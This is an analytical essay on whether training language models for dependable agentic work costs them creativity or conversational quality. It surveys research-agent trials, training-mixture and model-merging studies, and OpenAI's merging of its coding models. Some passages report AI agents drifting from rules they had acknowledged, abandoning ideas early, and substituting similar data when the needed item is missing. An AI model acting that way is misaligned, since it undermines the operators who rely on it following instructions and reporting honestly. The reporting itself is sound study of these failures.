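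The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after about five, once its first method gave some positive results. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. It never tried a new approach to the original problem, although it had more than 100 hours left.

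Both agents could ask a copy of the model to review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. The reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, where a researcher might have redesigned the experiments. David Africa, one of the graders, wrote that an agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

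The other three failures were poor judgement about what makes research publishable, poor awareness of the available time and money, and instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following rules it has acknowledged. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have disqualified them before review. The agents were therefore both unreliable and uninventive on the same task, so an agent trained to fix one problem at the expense of the other would still have failed.

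The researchers repeated the tables project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, to check whether OpenClaw had caused the poor result. This agent found real data of the right kind, which the first agent had hardly used. But it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly. Its paper made no new contribution either.

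### Whether these were failures of creativity

The paper's coauthors disagree about what went wrong. Some blame a lack of creativity, while others blame faulty reasoning or a tendency to settle on a conclusion too early. Kirgis and colleagues chose the phrase "creative problem solving" because it describes what the task required, and they acknowledge that it doesn't identify the cause.

The grades are inconclusive. The personas paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, its best mark in any category, and 1 out of 4 for clarity. The paper on tables got 2 for originality and 1 for quality. The agents began with several good ideas and then dropped them on weak evidence, so better judgement and more patience might have helped them more than a greater variety of ideas.

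Experiments on creativity mostly measure output diversity. A model that writes ten different openings to a ghost story can vary its first answer, but the research agents had to discover why an experiment had failed and think of a better one, which is a different skill. Training could reduce either skill without affecting the other, so evidence that post-training makes stories more alike doesn't show how much it harms research.

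The study has other limits. It covered only two questions, and the graders had already answered them in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. No human researcher was tested under the same six-day limit, and the original authors had spent much longer. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Some of the lead researchers are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias.

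The researchers also did not compare models before and after agentic training, so they can't say whether such training caused the lack of invention. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, whose AI research abilities the company had deliberately restricted. Developers have since released stronger models. The results are best read as describing what research demands from an agent, and two models current in mid-2026 did not meet those demands.

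### Ordinary mistakes in 900 runs

Most agents do more routine work. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read 900 records of agents handling files, extracting lines from long texts, analysing spreadsheets and querying databases. Three models had each attempted each of ten kinds of task 30 times. Roig drew this sample from a larger test, in which the models' success rates ranged from 58.5% to 92.2%.

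Agents repeatedly failed in four ways. They acted before checking the facts, for example by guessing how a database was organised. When something they needed was missing, they substituted something similar. Irrelevant data misled them. When tasks became demanding, they made badly formed tool requests, got stuck in endless loops and recovered from errors inconsistently.

An agent that can't find a customer shouldn't substitute one with a similar name. A model that stuck more closely to what it found would do better at such work. But the same tasks also required some flexibility. In one of them, the agent had to create two files in a folder that didn't exist yet. It could check for the folder first, or try to create the files, read the error message and then make the folder.

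Roig set the temperature to 0.4, below the usual default of about 0.7, to make the agents less random while still letting them try other paths after a failure. Roig has not yet tested whether this was the best setting. A temperature of 0.4 is a sensible compromise for routine work, where an agent needs a few alternatives only when something breaks.

Size was a poor guide to success. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, did only slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter Granite 4 Small on some tasks. These totals exaggerate the difference in scale, since Maverick uses only 17 billion of its parameters for any one word. Roig attributes DeepSeek V3.1's much better results mainly to reinforcement learning after its initial training, because DeepSeek V3 has the same architecture but scored lower.

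If this explanation is correct, post-training can make a model considerably more dependable at routine agentic work. That supports the argument's fifth step, that models trained for agentic settings can work well in them. But Roig did not measure whether the training made the model worse at conversation or fiction, and the two DeepSeek releases may differ in other ways.

### Whether an agent can afford to be less creative

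For routine work, the answer is mostly yes. A refund agent applies a known policy, so a shop would lose nothing if the agent wrote less inventive stories, as long as it could still recover when a tool failed or a customer gave the wrong order number. The Princeton group also measured larger gains in reliability on this kind of work.

The answer changes when an agent has to discover something and software can check the result. Kirgis and colleagues list several such systems, including AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes new programs and software tests each one. The operator of such a system needs only one of many attempts to succeed, so a model whose training made it favour one method could do worse.

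Open-ended work that can't be checked automatically is harder still. A research agent has to think of a new approach after the first one fails, then carry it out reliably for days without forgetting its instructions or its deadline. It needs both variety and consistency, because with more variety alone it would still abandon ideas too early, and with more consistency alone it might write the same weak paper every time.

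The argument's first step therefore holds for only part of what agents do. If training for dependability does reduce creativity, a developer would do better to separate routine work from open-ended work than to separate agents from chatbots. Ghost stories and agents' research would then count as open-ended work, and refunds and the airline's help page as routine work.

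## Training experiments: one model for both jobs or two

A developer who wants both a refund agent and a writing partner can train two models, or one model on both kinds of work. If the argument's fourth step is right, the single model will be clearly worse at one of the jobs. Since 2023, researchers have trained models on mixtures of agentic and non-agentic work, and many of these models have performed nearly as well as dedicated models or better. But the non-agentic work was mostly mathematics, programming or factual questions, and rarely conversation or fiction.

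### Teaching a chatbot to act

In *AgentTuning*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the chat versions of Llama 2 to act as agents. They had GPT-4 attempt six kinds of task, such as doing chores in a simulated house, shopping online and querying a database, and kept 1,866 records of attempts that succeeded or nearly did. They mixed these records with conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, drawn from a collection of about 60,000. After trying different proportions on the smallest model, they chose 20% agent data, which worked best on agent tasks that weren't in the training set.

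They also trained versions on the agent data alone and on the conversations alone. In the table, 1 is the average score of all the models they compared.

| Model and training | Practised agent tasks | New agent tasks | General tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, original chatbot | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| 7B, agent data only | 1.34 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 7B, conversations only | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
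| 7B, mixture | 1.96 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 70B, original chatbot | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| 70B, agent data only | 2.47 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 70B, conversations only | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 70B, mixture | 2.55 | 1.40 | 0.96 |

With agent data alone, the 7B model got much better at the tasks it was trained on, but it did worse than the original chatbot on new agent tasks and lost about two-thirds of its general score. Adding conversations reversed both losses and further improved its performance on the training tasks. Zeng and colleagues think this is because agents need general abilities such as planning and reasoning.

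The 70B model declined much less. Trained on agent data alone, it still beat the original chatbot on new agent tasks, and its general score fell by only about an eighth. Comparing training on the mixture with training on conversations alone is probably the best way to measure the effect of agent data on general ability. By that measure, the 7B model lost nothing and the 70B model lost 4%.

The general score includes MT-Bench, in which an AI judge marks short conversations out of ten, including some about writing or role-play. Training on the mixture changed the 7B chatbot's score from 6.26 to 6.11 and the 70B chatbot's from 6.85 to 7.26. The rise may come from the GPT-4 conversations in the mixture rather than the agent training. Learning to act therefore did little harm to conversation, although a quality score doesn't measure whether a model's stories have become more alike.

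These results also suggest that even a dedicated agent would benefit from plenty of conversation in its training, because the small models were worse agents without it.

In *Agent-FLAN*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on equal parts agent data and conversations. Most of the 24,703 agent examples showed a model calling software tools. Agent data often follows a rigid template of thoughts, actions and inputs. The researchers found that models learned this template quickly but the content slowly, so they rewrote 90% of the agent data as ordinary dialogue.

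Chen and colleagues compared the resulting models with models trained on general data alone, at three sizes. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and programming changed by between −0.3 and +1.1 percentage points. They interpret the mostly positive changes as a benefit of agent data, but most are small enough to be noise. They did not measure writing or conversation quality.

The study did examine one way an agent can fail as a chatbot, which is by calling tools when the user only wants to talk. To prevent this, it added training examples, drawn from 761 user queries, of ordinary requests made while tools were available and of requests for tools that didn't exist. When the right response was a plain reply, the 7B model wrongly used the agent template 9.9% of the time with these examples and 15.6% without them. Its score on a test of tool use hardly changed (66.0 with the examples and 66.3 without).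 So a few hundred well-chosen examples helped one model tell the two jobs apart while barely reducing its performance as an agent.

Both studies trained models to imitate records of good attempts. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning and train on a much larger scale. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which a model made over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks. The older models' general abilities changed very little, but they were trained on only a few thousand examples, so this is weak evidence about the effects of training on this scale.

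### What a model loses when it stops predicting text

Post-training also makes a model worse at predicting text, the task its base model learned first. Li and colleagues measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next word. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower is better.

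Li and colleagues compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with assistants made from them, on nine collections of text. The assistants were consistently worse at predicting the text, not only on web pages and scientific papers but even on chat records, the kind of text that assistants learn to produce. When both kinds of model were trained further on each collection, the assistants still lagged behind. Li and colleagues conclude only that the lost ability isn't trivial to recover, since different or longer training might restore it.

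Li and colleagues attribute this to planning. They think an assistant has to plan in order to act, and that planning leads it to concentrate its probability on text it can predict itself. When the assistants continued their own writing, they gave the most likely next word a probability of nearly 90% on average, compared with less than 70% for the base models. On text written by people, they were slightly less certain than the base models. The most common ten-word sequence (counting word fragments as words) appeared in an average of 60 out of 100 answers to the same prompt. Repeated passages came in the same order each time, with more varied text between them.

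The assistants' worse perplexity does not imply that they are worse to talk to. A chatbot's users want a good reply and rarely need an accurate estimate of what somebody else would have written. A model gets a worse perplexity if it would have answered a question better than the person in the chat record did.

The loss could matter to someone who needs the model to imitate many kinds of people, such as a novelist with a large cast or a researcher simulating a survey. For them, Li and colleagues suggest a system that switches between a base model and an assistant as needed. This supports using two models, but not the split proposed in the argument, because the chatbot and the agent would both count as assistants.

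### One model with a switch

Theory suggests that one model can keep two jobs separate, and many companies already sell models that are supposed to keep two modes of answering separate. A marker in the prompt selects either thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, or direct mode, in which it answers immediately.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* that hybrid models don't fully separate their thinking and direct modes. They counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which models use when they check or revise their reasoning. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B produced 646 of these words in direct mode, while an older Qwen model with no thinking mode produced none. In one case Qwen3 left the space for its reasoning empty, as instructed, but then interrupted its answer with "Wait — this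 is not correct". Alibaba's Qwen team later split the two modes into separate models.

The older model differed from Qwen3 in other ways, so Wang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained one version of a base model on 80,000 examples of thinking, another on 80,000 direct answers and a third on a mixture of the same total size. They did this with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

In thinking mode, the mixed Qwen model did about as well as the thinking specialist, getting 86.1% of problems right against 86.7%. In direct mode, its answers averaged 2,971 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 430 for the direct specialist, and contained frequent rethinking. This reasoning, leaked from thinking mode, made the answers slower and more expensive but also more accurate. The mixed model got 77% of the problems right in direct mode, compared with 53% for the direct specialist.

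Llama did worse, and it is the clearest case in these experiments of a single model scoring below a specialist. In thinking mode, its mixed version scored 72%, against 86% for the specialist, and on a harder set of competition problems it scored 10%, against 41%. Wang and colleagues conclude that mixing leaves thinking ability intact, but their figures show this only for Qwen. A little over half of the mixed model's training examples showed thinking, and Llama may have needed more of them.

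Wang and colleagues then tried four ways to reduce the leakage, this time starting from a Qwen model that had already been trained as an assistant. The table gives the average length and accuracy of the model's direct answers on MATH500 before and after each change.

| Change in training | Number of examples | Length in tokens | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More data | 20,000, then 140,000 | 2,214 to 776 | 60% to 64% |
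| Different questions for each mode | 40,000 | 1,438 to 943 | 62% to 62% |
| Two direct answers for every thinking one, up from one | 80,000 | 1,086 to 761 | 63% to 67% |
| Thinking first, then both modes | 140,000 | 776 to 586 | 64% to 64% |

Accuracy in thinking mode barely fell with any of these changes, and more data raised it. However, training in two phases with only 20,000 examples cut accuracy in direct mode from 60% to 47%.

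Their final recipe combined the largest dataset with two-phase training. Compared with ordinary mixing on 80,000 examples, it cut the telltale words on MATH500 from 5,917 to 522 without lowering accuracy. But on MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, accuracy in direct mode fell from 81% to 61%. Leaked reasoning had evidently accounted for much of the earlier accuracy there too. The assistant they started from had scored 66%, so direct mode ended up somewhat worse on these questions than before training.

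Refund requests and ghost stories should be easier to keep apart than Wang and colleagues' two modes, which dealt with the same kind of problem, often the very same question, with only a small marker to distinguish them. Leakage fell when each mode had its own questions, and a request for a refund has almost nothing in common with a request for a story. The models were also small. Still, the experiment shows that leakage can persist after training on 140,000 examples, and that developers have to check for it, because accuracy alone would have made it look like an improvement.

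### Training in stages, or all at once

*Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) reports the same problem that Zeng and colleagues found. Reinforcement learning on web search alone made a model better at searching but worse at general reasoning. To restore its reasoning, the researchers added a second training stage that mixes search tasks with mathematics, coding, logic and science. As in Zeng and colleagues' work, the model lost an ability that agents need, so the result isn't evidence that good agents must be dull in conversation.

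The Chinese company Zhipu AI, which also took part in the 2023 study, trains its general-purpose models for conversation, reasoning and agentic work. According to its technical report *GLM-5* (2026), the first stage of post-training mixes examples of all three, including writing and role-play. Reinforcement learning follows, first on reasoning, then on coding and search agents, and finally on general conversation.

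The last of these stages rewards empathy, natural style and good writing as well as correct answers. Zhipu includes replies written by skilled people, because training a model on its own output tends to make it wordy and formulaic, a narrowing that chatbot users might notice. In the reasoning stage, by contrast, the company dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, because learning went faster without it.

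Zhipu found that training a model for one goal after another can gradually weaken skills it learned earlier. Zhipu therefore ends training with a stage meant to restore those skills, in which saved copies of the model from earlier stages act as teachers. Its description of this stage gives no figures for how much the model had lost or recovered, so this confirms that the conflict exists but not how large it is.

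DeepSeek, another Chinese company, first tried to avoid the problem by combining reasoning, agentic work and human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). According to DeepSeek, this balanced the abilities and avoided the forgetting that often comes with separate stages.

Before that stage, DeepSeek trained specialists from the same base model in six areas, three of them agentic, as well as for writing and general questions. It then trained the general model on examples the specialists produced. DeepSeek reports that this model performed "only marginally below" the specialists and that reinforcement learning then almost closed the gap. This is the comparison needed to test the argument, since size and base model are held fixed, but DeepSeek describes the result in one sentence and gives no scores.

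### Merging specialists into one model

DeepSeek changed its method for the next generation. As *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains, the company replaced the combined stage with a technique called on-policy distillation, which uses more than ten specialists as teachers. The general model, or student, writes its own answer to a prompt. The specialist in that subject then gives its own probability for every possible next word at each point in the answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. In symbols, the student minimises

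w₁ · KL(p ‖ p₁) + w₂ · KL(p ‖ p₂) + …

where p stands for the student's probabilities, p₁, p₂ and so on for those of the specialists, and the weights w for the importance of each. KL is the same divergence that developers use as a penalty in training on human ratings.

A student that learned perfectly from a writing specialist would copy the specialist's variety as well as its quality, but an imperfect student could well lose some of that variety. This form of the divergence penalizes a student heavily for writing something the teacher would almost never write, but only lightly for leaving out some of what the teacher would write. For example, if the teacher uses three good openings for a ghost story, a student that uses only two of them incurs only a small penalty. A test that scores one story at a time would not detect this loss of variety.

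DeepSeek reports that distillation largely avoids the losses that often come from mixed reinforcement learning or from averaging the specialists' parameters. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), which covers a similar method, reports that averaging recovered 74% of the specialist's gain in understanding business material, but only about a third of the gain in following instructions. On agentic business tasks and general reasoning, the averaged model was worse than the starting model.

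The researchers' full method produced a merged model that kept every ability at 98.9% or more of the corresponding specialist's level. General reasoning lagged at first, and when the researchers merged in the reasoning specialist a second time, the model's agreement with another specialist fell below the level they required. The abilities did compete, but careful training made the remaining loss very small.

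A merged model can outperform the specialist models used as its teachers. *Train4Merge* (2026) compares two sets of specialists in agentic work, reasoning and visual perception. One set was trained by reinforcement learning, and its merged student averaged 60.0% across the three areas, compared with 58.4% for the specialists. The other set was trained on examples, and its student averaged 59.0%, compared with 59.9% for the specialists. That student kept only 44% of the specialist's gain in agentic work, so a good average can hide a substantial loss in the one area an agent's operator cares about.

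The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a merger of two teachers, one for agentic work and one for alignment, which includes refusing harmful requests. The merged model broadly matched both, with some gaps. Reflection also checked for "split-braining", in which a model's behaviour depends on cues in the prompt. A single model needs some of this dependence to apply refund rules strictly and still write inventive ghost stories. It becomes a fault when the cue is accidental, for example when a customer's request happens to be worded like the start of a story.

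Reflection's results also suggest that model size helps. When the company replaced a 100-billion-parameter teacher with a 501-billion-parameter one and kept the safety training the same, refusals of harmless requests fell by 48.7%. Telling harmless requests from harmful ones is similar to telling which differences in wording matter, so this result fits the expectation that the trade-off between robustness and responsiveness shrinks as models become more capable.

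Many developers now train specialist models as an intermediate step. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists several other companies' models with similar training, including KAT-Coder-V2, which is meant for agentic coding. Even a dedicated agentic model may therefore be made by merging narrower ones.

The finished models still behave somewhat differently in each job, partly because of the software around them. The software keeps all of DeepSeek-V4's earlier reasoning in context while the model is using tools, but in ordinary conversation it deletes that reasoning whenever the user sends a new message. Users can also choose among three levels of reasoning effort, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a similar setting that improves accuracy but makes answers longer. Settings like these give an operator some of the benefits of a specialised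 model without further training.

### What a fair test would need

Comparing a company's coding model with its general model seldom reveals much about the effect of specialization, because the two often differ in age, size or amount of training. In a fair test, researchers would start with copies of one base model and train one for conversation and writing, another for agentic work and a third for both.

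They would also have to decide what counts as the same amount of training. A company that builds one model instead of two can give it all the training the two would have received, so the third copy should get as much training as both specialists combined. A fourth copy could get only as much as one specialist. If the fourth fell short and the third did not, the problem would be too little training, which more computing power would fix. The mixed model in the hybrid-thinking study got only the smaller amount, so Llama's poor result is hard to interpret.

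Researchers should then test every copy on both jobs and score its consistency, prompt robustness, responsiveness and variety of stories as well as its average success. They should also ask users which copy they prefer. The argument holds only if the third copy is noticeably worse than a specialist at something users value, and if better methods of mixing or merging do not close the gap.

The published comparisons meet some of these conditions.

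| Comparison | How the single model did | What it covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeng and colleagues, 70B | 4% below the conversation-only model on general tests, and better than the agent-only model on agent tasks | Agent tasks, knowledge, mathematics, programming, conversation |
| Wang and colleagues, thinking mode | Level with the specialist for Qwen, 13 points below for Llama | Mathematics |
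| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | Gap almost closed, with no scores given | Six areas of reasoning and agentic work |
| *Train4Merge*, reinforcement learning | 1.6 points above the specialists on average | Agent tasks, reasoning, perception |
| *Branch and Consolidate* | At least 98.9% of each specialist's level | Reasoning, instructions, perception, business tasks |

Judged by average scores, the fourth step of the argument looks weak. The single models lost little in most of these comparisons, and the largest loss came from a small model trained with a simple method. But the argument says that varied writing conflicts with an agent's ability to repeat a success consistently, and none of the results in the table measures either quality. Only the oldest study in the table scored both agentic work and conversation. DeepSeek evaluated V4's writing, but compared it with that of Google's Gemini rather than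 DeepSeek's own writing specialist.

Some developers already have most of the models needed for this comparison. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes three specialists built from the same base model, one for chat, writing and general tasks, one for general agentic work and one for coding, which are then fused into a single model. This is close to the division the argument recommends. The developers could measure the conflict directly, for very little money, by asking the chat specialist and the fused model for a hundred ghost stories each, and by having the agentic specialist and the fused model process the same refunds ten times.

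## What AI companies did: separate models, then merged ones

OpenAI sold a separate line of coding models for most of a year and then merged it into its general-purpose models, while Alibaba's Qwen team started with a combined model and then split it. Companies see training results and usage data that outsiders don't, so their choices are some evidence. But these were business decisions, not controlled experiments. OpenAI usually changed several things at once when it replaced a model, and it might have made the same choice for commercial reasons whatever the models were like.

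### OpenAI's dedicated coding models

OpenAI has dropped a dedicated coding model twice. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its dedicated coding model Codex again, folding it into GPT-5.5* reports that the company shut down the first, Codex, in 2023 in favour of general-purpose models. It revived the name in May 2025 with codex-1, which it built from its reasoning model o3 and released alongside a coding agent, also called Codex. OpenAI still sells the agent, which now uses its general models.

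More coding models followed quickly. Neowin's *OpenAI's most advanced coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, is now available via API* describes GPT-5.1-Codex as a version of GPT-5.1 optimised for agentic coding, and lists two successors: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for long and complex tasks, and GPT-5.2-Codex. The last of the line, GPT-5.3-Codex, came out in early February 2026. At least two of these dedicated agentic models began as general-purpose or reasoning models, so the agentic and general-purpose lines were never wholly separate.

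In March 2026 OpenAI published scores that give some idea of what the specialisation achieved. The table compares the last coding model with the general models released before and after it.

| Test | GPT-5.2 (general, December 2025) | GPT-5.3-Codex (coding, February 2026) | GPT-5.4 (general, March 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working in a command-line terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 62.2% | 77.3% | 75.1% |
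| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 55.6% | 56.8% | 57.7% |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld-Verified) | 47.3% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| Finding obscure facts on the web (BrowseComp) | 65.8% | 77.3% | 82.7% |
| Knowledge work in 44 occupations (GDPval) | 70.9% | 70.9% | 83.0% |
| Financial analysis (FinanceAgent) | 59.5% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 92.4% | 92.6% | 92.8% |

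GPT-5.3-Codex was far better than GPT-5.2 at using a terminal or a desktop computer, and it was no worse at knowledge work, where each model matched or beat human professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. It did worse than GPT-5.2 at financial analysis, but so did GPT-5.4, so the focus on coding may not be the cause. Specialising for agentic work therefore seems to have done little harm to the model's other abilities. However, none of these tests covers conversation or fiction, where we would expect the harm if the argument for separate models is right. GPT-5.3-Codex was also about two months newer than GPT-5.2, so some of its gains might have appeared in any newer model.

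Test settings can also distort such comparisons. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex on the desktop test, then 74.0% after rerunning it with an option that keeps screenshots at their original resolution. This 9.3-point gain involved no further training and is larger than most of the differences between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4.

### What Altman said about GPT-5.2's writing

Users complained that GPT-5.2's prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, a February 2025 model that OpenAI had promoted as natural to talk to and useful for improving writing. When asked about this at a meeting with developers in January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding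 and engineering, and Altman said that with limited bandwidth "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another".

Altman blamed a shortage of effort, so his remark doesn't concede the argument's second step, that training for dependable work harms a model as a writer, though it sounds as if it does. If OpenAI neglected writing, more work on it should fix the problem without harming the coding, whereas if the two skills conflict, every improvement in the prose will make the coding worse, however many people work on it. Altman evidently had neglect in mind, since he hoped that later GPT-5 models would write much better than GPT-4.5.

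Altman's explanation may be incomplete, because neglect explains why a skill fails to improve better than it explains why a skill gets worse. Later training may also have eroded skills GPT-5.2 had learned earlier, a problem Zhipu had with its own models. As chief executive, Altman also has an obvious reason to describe a fault as a temporary oversight.

However, GPT-5.2 differed from GPT-4.5 in more than its coding training. Leviim's *ChatGPT Models Explained* lists GPT-4.5 as a large research preview for writing, so the two models may have differed in size and purpose from the start. OpenAI could determine what the coding training changed by comparing saved copies of GPT-5.2 from before and after it, but outsiders can't.

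The complaints are also about readability rather than variety, which is what most creativity experiments measured. Users said that GPT-5.2 was hard to read, which is a fault in individual answers and can occur even when a model doesn't repeat itself.

The argument's fifth step says that separate agentic models leave developers free to train chatbots for conversation. The timing of GPT-5.2 is some evidence against this. OpenAI already had a separate coding line when it made GPT-5.2, and it announced GPT-5.2-Codex in the same month, yet it still put most of its effort on the general model into reasoning and coding. Someone who favours separate models could fairly reply that GPT-5.2 was itself meant for professional work, so OpenAI had never really tried a model devoted to conversation. If so, building a separate agentic model is not enough, and the developer also has to put the freed effort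 into training for conversation.

Altman then predicted that the future would mostly belong to very good general-purpose models, and added that even models focused on coding should write well. Good writing is useful in a coding agent because the agent has to explain to a programmer what it changed and why. A programmer who can't follow the explanation can't safely approve the work.

### How the coding line ended

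OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 and described it as its first main reasoning model to include the coding abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex. In *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the new model beat GPT-5.3-Codex on all the relevant benchmarks, and wondered whether OpenAI had merged the two lines. OpenAI had merged them, but the benchmark claim was slightly too strong, because GPT-5.3-Codex still scored two points higher on the terminal test.

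Seven weeks later Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, said that since GPT-5.4 "there's no separate coding line anymore" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison took this as confirmation that OpenAI would not release a GPT-5.5-Codex.

The scores suggest that OpenAI lost very little coding performance by merging its models. But GPT-5.4 was a month newer than the specialist it replaced, which favours the general model in this comparison. A GPT-5.4-Codex might have beaten both, but OpenAI never released one, so nobody outside the company can test this.

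The general model also did well against earlier browser agents. On the Online-Mind2Web test, GPT-5.4 completed 92.8% of tasks, compared with 70.9% for the agent mode of OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. One customer tried GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 websites for property taxes and homeowners' associations. It succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time and always within three attempts, while earlier computer-use models had managed roughly 73–79%. OpenAI chose to publish this result, so it is probably flattering. For unattended work, the first-attempt rate matters more than the success rate within three attempts, unless there is a way to detect failed attempts.

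OpenAI also gave operators ways to adapt the single model to their own work. They can give it standing instructions and set rules for when it must ask for confirmation. A shop could, for instance, let the agent pay small refunds by itself and require a clerk's approval for large ones, using the same model for both.

This merger was narrower than Huet's words might suggest. In March 2026, most everyday ChatGPT conversations did not run on GPT-5.4. According to Leviim, the default was GPT-5.3 Instant, a quick-answering model that kept this role until 5 May. OpenAI wrote that it expected its Instant and Thinking models to "evolve at different speeds". The company had therefore combined coding with long reasoning for professional work but left casual conversation to another model, an arrangement that someone who favors separate models could accept.

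A fuller merger came in the autumn. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Sol on 22 September in Codex and in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT where users delegate long tasks to an agent. On 7 October it brought the model to ordinary chats, where paying customers got it for everything from instant replies to the second-highest level of reasoning. For a few weeks, a model with the same name answered most of these customers' casual questions and ran their agents.

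### Why OpenAI might have merged them

OpenAI itself gave one reason for merging the models, which was to simplify the choice for Codex users. A programmer who has to decide between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex for each task may well pick wrongly or not bother. This reason doesn't tell us whether training a model for one job makes it worse at another.

Training on one kind of work may also improve a model's performance on others. Agentic work increasingly includes documents, spreadsheets and web research as well as code, and Huet described GPT-5.5 as stronger at "any task on a computer". GPT-5.4 scored 12 points higher than the coding specialist on knowledge work and more than five points higher on web search. If an agent has to read a contract before it edits the software that enforces it, a model trained only to code is at a disadvantage. Zeng and colleagues' small models also struggled with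 new agent tasks after training on agent data alone.

Cost probably mattered too, since each line of models needs its own training, testing and safeguards. Companies did not clearly pass any savings on to customers. OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-5.4, up from $1.75 for GPT-5.2, though it said the new model needed fewer tokens for the same work. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 cost about 20% more to use than GPT-5.4, even after accounting for its shorter outputs.

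Merging has its own drawback, because giving a general model the coding ability of a specialist also makes it as capable of hacking. OpenAI placed GPT-5.4 in the same high-risk category for cybersecurity as GPT-5.3-Codex and gave it similar protections, including systems that monitor requests and sometimes block them. It warned that these would block some legitimate requests. With separate models, a company could limit the strictest protections to the coding product, so they wouldn't affect people who only wanted help with tasks such as writing fiction.

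Any of the reasons for merging could have persuaded OpenAI even if the merged model were slightly worse to talk to. Outsiders can infer only that the company thought the benefits outweighed any loss in conversation quality, and it may have misjudged what its chat users value. Selling a single model also reveals little about how a company trained it, since DeepSeek sells one model that it makes by merging more than ten specialist models.

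The history fits a pattern Andrew Ng described in 2024, in which abilities that began as tuning for narrow uses become part of the large providers' general models. OpenAI has gone through this cycle twice with coding. On that view, a dedicated model is often a temporary stage, and OpenAI might well sell another one the next time a narrow skill becomes valuable before its general models have it.

### Whether the writing recovered

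Altman's promise of better writing offers a rough test of whether neglect was the cause. If it was, the prose should have improved once OpenAI paid attention to it, even as the models kept getting better at agentic work. The evidence so far is mixed and consists mainly of complaints and the company's own remarks.

The early signs were moderately good. Human raters preferred GPT-5.4's slide presentations to GPT-5.2's 68% of the time, partly because they were more visually varied. So a model that had just absorbed a coding specialist became more varied in at least one kind of creative work, although good slides don't imply readable prose. In September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the larger sibling of Sol. The announcement quoted John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street, who said the model communicated in a way that was easier for developers to follow. OpenAI chose that quotation itself,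 and in the same announcement it called Astra the best model for software engineering to date.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers found the models' summaries needlessly difficult to understand. Users had made a very similar complaint about GPT-5.2 ten months earlier. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed substantial changes the company made to the models in the three or four days before launch, but he acknowledged that creative taste and ease of use still needed work.

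The testers' other comments don't fit the argument well. They complained that the models got stuck in unproductive loops and abandoned tasks too early, and one tester's project performed worse after days of attempted improvements. They also praised Astra for noticing problems that other models missed and for finding unconventional solutions. If agentic training traded creativity for dependability, a model built for professional work should be reliable and unimaginative, but these testers described one that was inventive, erratic and hard to read. This is only weak evidence, because there were few testers and their reports are anecdotal.

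Some chat users were unhappy too. OpenAI has set a date for retiring GPT-5.6, a model from July 2026. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of the older model consider GPT-6.2 inferior. People who dislike a change are more likely to post about it than people who don't notice it, so such reactions are a bad guide to what most users think.

The fans' attachment to GPT-5.6 is more informative. That model came after the coding line had ended, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes its main version, GPT-5.6 Sol, as designed for complex work in coding, research, cybersecurity, science, computer use and design. The list doesn't include conversation, yet Blake calls GPT-5.6 a popular chat model. So people who use a model to chat can become attached to it even if OpenAI built it largely for work, which counts against the argument's third step,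 at least for these users.

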